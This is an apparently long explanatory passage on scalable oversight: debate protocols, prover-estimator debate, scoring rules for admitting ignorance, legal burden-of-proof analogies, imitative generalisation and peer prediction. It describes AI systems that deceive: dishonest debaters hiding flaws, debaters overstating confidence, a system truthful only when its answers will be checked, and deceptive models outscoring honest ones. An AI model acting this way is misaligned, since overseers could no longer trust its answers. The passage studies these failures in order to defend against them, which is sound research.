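*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that the judge has very little to do if one debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a single step as wrong. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater can win in time roughly proportional to T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

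The honest debater would go through every step of the million-step argument, predicting what a person would say about each one. The judge would then look at the step the debater found to be false.

People do not always give the same answer, so a second version of the protocol treats human judgement as partly random. Suppose one debater reviews the published studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. When it leaves out a study as flawed, it must estimate the probability that a person would agree. If it says 75% and the opponent objects, several people judge the study. The first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and loses otherwise.

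If nobody objects, the debaters need a random outcome to continue. Each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

A dishonest debater might still tell many small lies. Suppose a contract passes only if reviewers object to none of its 1,000 clauses, and they would never object to any of them. If the debater puts the chance of an objection at 0.1% for every clause, the contract's estimated chance of passing falls from 100% to 37%. The judge would need thousands of opinions to expose the lie about any one clause.

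The theorem therefore applies only if small changes in the judgements have a limited effect on the result. There must be a fixed K such that, if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows with K<sup>2</sup>. In the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, but this number does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the majority result more reliable.

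A debater must also be able to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI system may find answers through computations that cannot be written out in such a form at a manageable length. Their protocol cannot verify those answers.

Another approach, studied by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in *How to Avoid Debate*, has a single AI system prove the result of a computation that relies on human judgement, without a second debater. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The full computation also has to be fixed at the start.

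### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol in which nobody has to write out the whole argument or locate a flaw. The debater that defends an answer is called the prover, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate works like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
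2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

At each level, the scoring compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims. At the end, it compares the last probability with the human verdict. The prover gains if it predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses if it predicted wrongly.

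Suppose an argument has ten parts that must all be true, and the estimator thinks one is false but doesn't know which. It gives each part a probability of 90%. If the estimator is right and the prover can't find the false part either, the prover can only pick a part and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is true and the prover gains 0.1, but once in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so on average the prover gains nothing. If all ten parts are true, however, the prover gains 0.1 every time. An honest prover can therefore gain from the estimator's doubts, while a dishonest prover that can't find the false part of its own argument gains nothing on average.

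The honest prover's gain from challenging a part shrinks as the number of necessary parts grows. With 1,000 parts, the estimator can give each one a 99.9% probability of being correct and still give the whole argument a probability of zero. The prover then gains only 0.001 by challenging a part, which may be too little to make up for what it lost when the estimator rejected its answer.

The protocol therefore guarantees success for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. Suppose someone changes the answers to the smaller claims at random, with each answer changing with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if

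P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

In the earlier example, where two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, changing a random quarter or so of the supporting papers reverses the conclusion every time, so ρ must be about 4. If an argument has n parts that must all be true, changing one at random always defeats the argument, and each part has a 1/n chance of being the one changed, so ρ is n.

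The main theorem has one guarantee for honest provers and one against dishonest provers. Whatever the estimator does, an honest prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of levels, if it can answer every smaller claim and has a stable argument. This is possible because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so an honest prover that catches the estimator late in the debate can recover its earlier losses.

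For any prover, even without stability, some estimator can also limit the prover's average reward to 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. So if training always lets the estimator adapt to the prover's current strategy, provers earn the most reward by answering correctly.

The estimator may need a lot of computing power. The bound on the computation it needs includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, this factor is already about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it uses the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. The original 2025 version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected.

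Barnes was impressed by the technical work but not convinced it solved the problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post that announced the protocol, Barnes wrote that it should not be a "substantial update" about obfuscated arguments. The difficulty had always been to accept sound long arguments while rejecting unsound ones, and a judge can easily be safe by rejecting both. The protocol rejects both when the only available arguments are unstable. In the same discussion, Irving said the estimator also needs to know what the prover knows, because a much stronger prover could hide flaws from it.

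### What happened in training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on questions about passages that often ran to several thousand words. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed its behaviour. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's average reward stayed near zero.

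One debate between the 3-billion-parameter models suggests a reason. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The theorem assumes a prover that can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts, so these results do not contradict it, and Guan and Hou do not claim that they do.

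They argue that the failures are structural rather than a result of small models. Their experiments can't establish this, because they themselves list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also did not test obfuscated arguments. But the protocol can only help if training gets close to the theorem's equilibrium, and in these runs it did not.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

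Training may be easier if honesty is a debater's best strategy whatever its opponent does. Li and colleagues designed a protocol with this property for the same class of stable arguments. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones and states which are true. The opponent then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers.

To do this, the opponent gives each smaller claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues from that claim until a person judges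 the last one.

If the conclusion is false, correcting all the prover's false answers would reverse it, so those answers must have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so the opponent picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, it catches the prover with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

An argument with three levels of majority votes, each among 99 claims with two thirds in favour, has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Its ρ is only about 4, so each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and 300 debates would catch it more than 99% of the time. The 20-level logic argument has a similar number of claims at the bottom, but each split has two necessary parts, so ρ is 2 and the chance of catching the flaw is only 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>. Reaching 99% would take about 4.8 million debates.

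The opponent only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which answer is false. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average.

Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that a protocol cannot avoid the many judgements needed to check the logic argument if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers. Being right 90% of the time about a 20-level argument of this shape would take at least 839,000 judgements, counting both those people make and those the honest opponent predicts. A protocol that needs fewer would have to use some information about how people reach their judgements.

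### True answers that remain out of reach

Each protocol leaves some true answers without an argument that the judge can use:

| Protocol | True answers it cannot support |
|---|---|
| Plain debate between limited debaters | Those whose arguments are too long for the debaters to search for flaws |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Those whose human-checkable arguments are too long to write out, or whose results depend too much on small changes in human judgement |
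| Prover-estimator debate | Those for which the prover has only unstable arguments, or cannot answer all the smaller claims |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Those for which the prover has only arguments above the sensitivity limit, or cannot answer all the smaller claims |

Mathematical proofs often fall into the last two rows because a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

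The physics arguments from 2020 do not fit this division well. Like proofs, they depend on many necessary steps, but the steps are in ordinary language and a person has to judge them. Barnes does not think prover-estimator debate solves these examples. Some may be short enough to write out in full, but the judge might still have to be 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

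## Rewarding a debater who says that nobody can tell

If debate cannot establish the true answer to a question, the best result is usually for the debaters to say so. "Nobody can tell" is a correct reply to the question of how the Roman coin landed. But training will produce that reply only if a debater gets more reward for it than for a confident guess.

### Proving that a question cannot be settled

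In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed telling the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If debaters didn't have to justify their ignorance, they could win by pleading ignorance about everything. In their holiday example, a debater might say that nobody can confidently choose between Alaska and Bali because the two are too different to compare. To rebut this, the opponent would have to name an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's view, no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

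Debaters can test some pleas of ignorance by playing a game. Suppose they have 100 moves to settle who would win a board game with perfect play, and one debater says that this will take too long. They then play the game, with the opponent trying to win quickly and the debater who made the plea trying to hold out. If the opponent wins within 100 moves, the question could be settled in time. If not, the plea succeeds. The debater can't prove the plea just by showing that very long games exist. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10<sup>47</sup>.

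Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees. Two players, Max and Min, want a high and a low final score respectively, and Max moves first. The debaters argue about whether the score under best play is at most 4, and each can play only one move.

- **Ignorance cannot be proved.** Some paths in the first tree run to a third move, but Min does not need them. Whatever Max plays, Min has a reply that ends the game at 4 or 2. Two moves are enough to prove the claim, so a plea of ignorance fails.
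- **Ignorance can be proved.** In the second tree, the score under best play is 5, so the claim is false. Max starts down the longer path. Min can leave it only by ending the game at 10, which is well above 4, so Min stays on it. The two moves are now used up and there is no final score. Max has not proved that the claim is false, but has proved that two moves cannot establish it.

A plea about a lost fact can work in a similar way. One debater says that no surviving trace favours heads or tails, and the opponent can defeat this by producing a single trace that does. For the Roman coin, the opponent has no such trace to produce. The opponent has none for the coin on camera either, but there the debaters know the result and cannot show it, so the accurate plea is "the judge cannot tell". No debate can do better than chance on that coin, so the judge loses nothing by accepting the plea.

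### Pleas that bury the truth

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the reward for admitting ignorance must be balanced. Debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, though trainers would notice if debaters did this all the time. If a debater can't win by pointing out that its opponent should have admitted ignorance, the opponent could give an answer anyway, and trainers might not notice.

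One debater's claim that nobody can tell can also hide something that the debaters could have shown. In Kovařík and Carey's odd-number debate with one turn too few, a debater could make this claim succeed by staying silent, even though the two debaters could have settled the question together.

Tacit knowledge has the same weakness. A model that recognises a tumour by its overall look has no answer to an opponent who says that the scan is inconclusive. In 2005, a debater who said that nobody could tell what colour dinosaurs were would have beaten any opponent, even though the pigment had survived in fossils. When a debater wins by saying that nobody can tell, the win shows only that this opponent could not settle the question under these rules, so it may still be possible to find the answer.

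### Why counting wins rewards overclaiming

A debater who knows something about a claim but can't prove it can give a probability. Barnes and Christiano found that this fails if the reward depends only on who wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's figure looks better whenever the claim is true, so that debater wins 98% of the time. Training debaters to win therefore teaches them to overstate their confidence.

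Their solution is to train debaters on their average score instead of their wins, using a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score when it reports its real probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to whatever turned out to be true. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Debater's claim | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
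|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The honest debater is now ahead by an average of about 0.086 nats per debate (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Over 100 debates, the overclaiming debater would typically gain 0.02 nats in each of 98, lose 5.3 in each of the other two, and end up 8.6 nats behind.

The same holds for any probability. If the true chance is p and a debater reports q, its average score is

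p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p. The debater therefore does best by reporting p exactly.

Under this rule, a debater does not need a special way to say it doesn't know how a fair coin landed, because it can answer 50%. That earns −0.69 whether the coin landed heads or tails. Claiming a 99% chance of heads would earn −0.01 half the time and −4.61 the other half, an average of −2.31.

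### Scores for answers that never come out

A scoring rule can be applied only if the outcome is known. The experimenters in the physics debates knew the answers to their questions, but nobody will ever know how the Roman coin landed, so there is no result to put into the formula. The only substitute available within the debate is the judge's belief.

Suppose the judge ends the debate believing that the probability of heads is b. The trainers can then give each debater the average of its two possible scores, weighted by that belief:

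b ln q + (1 − b) ln(1 − q).

This is the earlier expression with b in place of p, so a debater does best by reporting b. The rule now rewards accuracy about the judge's belief instead of about the coin.

If the judge correctly thinks that heads and tails are equally likely, the debaters will learn to say 50%. But if the judge mistakenly believes that Roman coins landed heads 70% of the time, and no argument changes that belief, a debater who says 50% scores −0.693, while one who says 70% scores −0.611. Training then rewards debaters for repeating the judge's mistake. Debate is useful here because an honest debater may be able to correct the mistake by explaining how coins behave, but the result can be no better than what the judge believes at the end.

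The scoring rule was meant to stop debaters from claiming to know more than they do, but when the judge can't see the facts, it rewards them for claiming to know less. If both debaters saw tails on camera and the judge remains at 50%, a debater who reports a 99% chance of tails scores −2.31, while one who reports 50% scores −0.69.

### How sure a debater should be before it answers

Users often want an answer or an admission of ignorance, without a probability. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A debater whose answer has probability p of being right expects to earn p − c(1 − p). This is more than zero when

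p > c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

With a fair coin, a debater should abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1 point. With a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the debater should still say "heads" unless the penalty is more than about 2.3 points. So whether to answer depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, as well as on the evidence.

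For a lost fact, the trainers can't tell which answers to penalise, so they would again have to rely on the judge's belief, and p would become the probability the judge gives to the answer. Where the truth is known, they can choose any penalty for a wrong answer, and it is zero in most tests of language models.

### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to two stages of training.

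In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays are what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, because no pattern in the data lets a model work out one person's birthday from other people's. They prove a lower limit on the model's errors that depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. If s is the singleton rate, then with a probability of at least 99%,

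error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A question about someone's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. The limit is useful only when a question has many possible wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to a coin toss.

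Post-training, the second stage, could teach a model to avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. When a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

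Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer containing made-up details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks and of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. If reward models give higher scores to confident, detailed answers, the models being trained learn to fabricate details. A debate judge who is impressed by confidence would have the same effect.

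Kalai and colleagues recommend stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the formula above solved for the penalty. (They list a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) With an explicit threshold, one model can do best at every level of caution. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be.

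Very small penalties would discourage some guesses. For a birthday about which the model knows nothing, a penalty of 1/364 of a point makes guessing no better than abstaining. For a coin flip, the penalty has to be a full point, because a guess is right half the time.

Penalties deter only guesses that the model recognises as guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can also give wrong answers by repeating common human misconceptions, not just by guessing at random. A model that is 95% confident of a misconception will state it even when the threshold for answering is 90%.

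### What courts do when the evidence is balanced

Courts have long had to decide cases in which nobody can tell what happened. In a civil case in a common-law country, the court normally accepts a claim if it is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two related rules. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses "burden of persuasion" for the rule that applies when the evidence is evenly balanced, and "burden of proof" for the rule that divides the task of presenting evidence between the parties. Suppose a gambler sues for winnings on a bet that a coin landed heads, and no evidence of how it landed has survived. The gambler loses because he has the burden of persuasion. The court acts as if the coin had landed tails, although it has no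 reason to think so. Over many such cases with fair coins, it would be wrong half the time.

In ordinary reasoning, it is usually a mistake to treat a claim as false because nobody has proved it. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses the view that this is legitimate in a trial, where everyone knows the standard of proof in advance. Knowing the standard may make the procedure fair, but it does not explain why doubt should count against one party rather than the other. Sanchirico (1996) wrote in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation* that researchers who looked only at how courts decide under uncertainty had struggled to find a convincing explanation.

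One alternative is to look at how the rules affect behaviour before anyone goes to court. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, study accident cases in which the law is meant to make people take care. They show that the preponderance standard serves this purpose best if the court ignores how much care people like the defendant usually take.

In the gate-crasher's paradox, 600 of the 1,000 people at a concert got in without paying, and all the ticket stubs have been lost. If the organiser sues a member of the audience picked at random, there is a 60% chance that this person did not pay. Under Demougin and Fluet's rules, the court should disregard that figure and start from even odds, so the organiser loses if there is no other evidence.

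A debate judge who wants the truth should do the opposite and use the 60%, as with a bent coin. The court must either order payment or refuse to, but a trainer can also give both debaters nothing and record the question as unsettled.

### When somebody destroyed the evidence

If a party destroyed evidence or refuses to produce it, a court may infer that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose shop kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

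The inference is sound if people are more likely to destroy evidence that hurts them. Suppose someone who bet on heads owned the only recording of the toss and erased it. If such people erase 90% of recordings that show tails and 10% of those that show heads, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of tails. The erasure is itself a trace that favours one answer, so the result is not a lost fact in the strict sense. A fire that would have burned the recording whatever it showed leaves the odds unchanged.

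The same reasoning could apply to an AI debater that controlled the disputed records and deleted them. It does not help with evidence that was lost before anyone had a reason to destroy it.

### Who should lose when both sides are silent

A party that presents no evidence may be hiding it or may never have had any. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator who cannot tell which and sees only what the two parties choose to submit. He derived a simple decision rule for the arbitrator that depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

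The effect can be large even when neither side shows anything. In the earlier model, each side may have proof of how a fair coin landed and conceals proof that hurts it. Suppose the side arguing for heads has proof 90% of the time and the side arguing for tails has it 50% of the time. If both are silent, the odds of heads to tails are 0.1 to 0.5, so the probability of tails is 83%. The better-informed side should lose unless it produces evidence.

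*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) uses this effect to compare arbitration in which the parties argue their cases with arbitration in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Hearing both parties works better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because an arbitrator who assigns the burden of proof well can learn from contests that seem inconclusive.

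Demougin and Fluet build on Shin's work with a numerical example that fits their case of a patient suing a physician. Both sides have a partial record of the treatment. Either may also be able to obtain the full record, and will show it if doing so helps their side. Out of 1,000 careful treatments, 78 leave a particular partial record, and the full record would help the physician in 68 of these and the patient in 10. Out of 1,000 careless treatments, 134 leave the same partial record, and the full record would help the physician in only four of these.

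The table shows how many cases remain in which neither side produces the full record.

| Chance of having the full record | Silent cases per 1,000 careful treatments | Silent cases per 1,000 careless treatments | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 60% | 31 | 54 | Physician |
| Physician 80%, patient 60% | 18 | 53 | Physician |
| Physician 60%, patient 80% | 29 | 28 | Patient |

The partial record is identical in all three rows, but in the last row the patient's silence is suspicious enough to reverse the verdict. The cost of providing information can matter as well as access to it. In a model where two advocates pay to provide information, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) found in *The War of Information* that the best burden of proof favours the advocate with the higher costs.

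None of this helps with the coin on camera or the Roman coin. Shin's contests only seem inconclusive, but these debates are inconclusive because both debaters are certain to have nothing to show.

### Making pleas of ignorance more honest

A burden of proof also changes what a party gains by hiding evidence. *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test* (Kim, 2016) models parties who can choose between a neutral expert and one who will suppress unfavourable findings. Neither expert can fabricate evidence. The party with the burden loses unless it shows favourable evidence, so it gains nothing by concealing unfavourable evidence and has no reason to prefer the biased expert.

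One could put the burden of proof on the debater who gives a definite answer. By Kim's reasoning, that debater would gain nothing by hiding evidence. But the balance problem would return, because the opponent wins if the question stays open and so would have a strong reason to hide any evidence that might settle it. Putting the burden on the debater who says that nobody can tell would weaken that incentive, but that debater often cannot prove that evidence does not exist.

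Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, describe how a party might signal that it has no evidence. When legal advice is expensive, parties without evidence pay for it so that the judge will not hold their silence against them. Parties with very unfavourable evidence may also pay for advice and conceal what they have. But those with moderately unfavourable evidence save the fee and disclose it, so the court learns more than it would if advice were free.

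Trainers could similarly deduct f points when a debater pleads ignorance. The debater would then answer whenever p − c(1 − p) exceeded −f, which lowers the threshold for p to (c − f)/(1 + c). If a mistake loses 3 points and a plea loses 0.4, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. The deduction would discourage empty pleas but also encourage some guesses.

The judge may help more by saying in advance who will lose if nobody adds anything. Demougin and Fluet show that expectations about the verdict can be self-fulfilling when submitting evidence is costly. If physicians expect to lose on a partial record, they will produce the full one whenever it helps them, so their silence suggests that it doesn't, and the judge is right to rule against them. If they expect to win, they won't bother, so their silence is no longer suspicious and the judge may be right to rule for them. Both patterns can be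 stable, although one may encourage careful treatment more than the other.

In Demougin and Fluet's model, a judge removes the bad pattern by making a binding announcement halfway through the case. They compare this to German civil procedure, in which a judge may warn a party that it is likely to lose without better evidence. A debate judge could give the same warning after the opening statements, and a debater with unused evidence would then have a reason to present it.

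### Leaving the verdict at 50–50

The judge can also admit ignorance. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a design that he and his collaborators at New York University and Anthropic were testing. Two AI debaters each argue for an assigned answer to a two-option question, and a human judge states their confidence in each answer. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, the debater defending it gets a small reward and its opponent gets a small penalty.

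The judge should favour an answer with high confidence only after seeing fully satisfactory evidence for it. If a debater's case is incomplete, the judge should still say 50–50, even if that debater was clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections. Bowman accepts that many debates will end without an answer, as long as the answers that do emerge are right. He expects a successful case to look much like a proof, so some debates may be very long and expensive.

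This avoids part of the balance problem. Neither debater can win by saying that nobody can tell, so the one with the true answer always has a reason to show what evidence it can. For the Roman coin, a judge who follows the instructions stays at 50–50 and both debaters get nothing. But each debater has an assigned side, so its only reason to tell the judge that the other is also short of evidence is to weaken the other's case. The judge has to notice without help that neither has proved its answer.

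Bowman and his colleagues tried the design with people in all the roles. The debaters, mostly from the university's competitive debating team, had read a long story, and the judges could see only the short passages that the debaters quoted. After several months of practice, the judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time and confidently chose the wrong one 6% or 7% of the time. So they had some doubt about more than half of their mistakes, but strict instructions and long training had not prevented the confident ones.

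According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one goal of debate is a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes. Bowman's judges get feedback on whether their verdicts were right, which should help them learn how confident to be, given their evidence. Judges can get that feedback only on questions whose answers somebody knows. Bowman plans to train judges on such questions and then have them judge much harder, less familiar ones, and he calls it a big open question whether their skill will carry over.

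## Ways to get an answer without an argument

Trainers can also make Bowman's bet about the system that gives the answers, testing it on questions whose answers they can check and trusting it on the rest. Several other methods produce answers without requiring anyone to argue for them.

### Trusting a source with a good record

Suppose two different AI systems have each answered 200 questions about whether a scan shows a tumour, and biopsies later settled every case. One system was right 95% of the time and the other 60%. They now disagree about a new scan, and neither can explain its answer. If a tumour was as likely as not, each system is equally accurate on both kinds of scan, and their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of the better system's answer are

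(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 12.7.

The numerator is the chance that the better system is right and the other is wrong, and the denominator is the chance of the reverse. The better system's answer is therefore about 93% likely to be correct, although nobody has given a reason for it.

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. A source that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random questions without a mistake. Trainers would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence.

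A source's track record can help when its answer rests on tacit knowledge, hidden facts or a very long argument, because it doesn't matter why the source can't persuade the judge. But the judge can't use a track record to choose between two debaters that are copies of one model, because they share the same record. The trainers would have to ask the model directly.

The inference also requires the new questions to resemble the old ones. Suppose a system reads 98% of easy scans and 70% of hard ones correctly, and 90% of the scans with a biopsy were easy. Its accuracy on the scans with a biopsy is then about 95%. If all the scans without a biopsy are hard, its accuracy on those will be only 70%. Trainers can correct for this if they can recognise a hard scan.

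Track records cannot correct for a source that knows when somebody will check its answer. Suppose trainers think a system is equally likely to be always truthful or to follow an instrumental policy, under which it is reliably truthful only when its answer will be checked. Both kinds of system pass every test, so the odds between them are still even after 300,000 correct answers. If the instrumental system is right half the time when nobody can check, the trainers should expect 75% accuracy on those questions. Only a test that the source cannot distinguish from an unchecked question would change the odds.

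### Judging a guide instead of each answer

Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, now better known as imitative generalisation. A model fits a readable set of background claims to data. People judge these claims, rather than the model's answers one by one, and then use them to answer new questions themselves.

Suppose a set of labelled photographs, D, shows huskies only on snow, while a set of unlabelled ones, D′, includes huskies on grass. A neural network might learn that huskies look like wolves, or that a photograph with a lot of white at the bottom shows a husky. Both rules fit D perfectly, but people find the rule about wolves far more plausible. The method uses that judgement as follows:

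1. A program proposes a guide z, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf."
2. People judge how plausible the guide is before they see the data, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
3. People judge how likely each label in D would be if the guide were correct, and a model learns to predict these judgements too.
4. The program searches for the guide z* with the highest score, which is log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). Here P stands for the probabilities people would give, and the sum runs over every photograph x in D and its label y.
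5. People use z* to label a sample of D′, and another model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The score combines people's prior beliefs with the evidence, as Bayes' rule does. Suppose people think the wolf rule is 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, but for some photographs in D, the snow rule gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the wolf rule gives it 50%. It takes eleven such photographs to overturn people's preference for the wolf rule.

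People decide how to extend the old examples to new ones, and the models imitate people only on the kinds of question they were trained on. This avoids the main weakness of relying on a track record, which is that a model that is right about the old examples may be wrong about the new ones.

Imitative generalisation is meant to capture tacit knowledge. A model that has seen a million scans could in principle supply a guide that lets a doctor read the next one. But the guide would be hard to write, because a text containing everything a vision model knows might be impossibly long, and the knowledge may be impossible to put into words. A blind person using written instructions to interpret an image would have to calculate the edges of objects pixel by pixel.

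The guide could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. People could then let the network find the ears and the tail, and judge only how it combines them. But the notes may be false. If someone labels a snow detector as a husky detector, the network still fits D just as well, so people have to notice that the detector ignores ears and tails.

Another objection is that people are bad at judging how plausible even a simple scientific claim is, let alone thousands of connected ones. But they may only need to say whether a given change makes the guide more plausible, perhaps with help from a debate. Nobody knows whether this would be enough, and the method is still closer to a research proposal than a finished algorithm.

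A guide does little to establish an isolated hidden fact. It could include the sentence "The coin on camera landed heads", but people would find "tails" equally plausible. The data can be evidence for one over the other only if they include some effect of the toss.

### Comparing answers given separately

Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards a source for answers that help to predict what other sources say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question separately. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing a second model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is

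log P(peer's answer | own answer) − log P(peer's answer).

The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. Suppose two models watch a blurred recording of a fair coin toss, and each reads it correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other. If both report what they saw, they agree 82% of the time. The table uses natural logarithms and shows what one model earns if the other model is honest and the expert expects honesty.

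| The model reports | Agreement with an honest peer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What it saw | 82% | 0.22 |
| Always "heads" | 50% | −0.26 |
| The opposite of what it saw | 18% | −0.75 |

If one model reports honestly, the other does best by reporting honestly too. Debate could not achieve this for the coin on camera because one debater always gained from lying. But if both models report the opposite of what they saw, they again agree 82% of the time and score 0.22. Qiu and colleagues' theorem allows for such ties, since it states that if everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium scores higher. The trainers still need some reason to think that the models have settled on the honest equilibrium.

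In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better as a training signal than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Peer prediction resisted deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. A weak expert can work out less of the answer alone than a strong one, so it has to rely on the other models' answers. A misleading answer therefore damages the expert's predictions more and earns a lower score.

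The correlation between scores and accuracy varied greatly by subject. It was about 0.8 across topics in biology and mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. This is discouraging for questions about hidden facts, which tend to have more in common with general knowledge than with mathematics. In groups of four, deceptive models also outscored honest ones once at least two of the four were deceptive, although a much smaller expert sometimes avoided this.

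### When the sources share their mistakes

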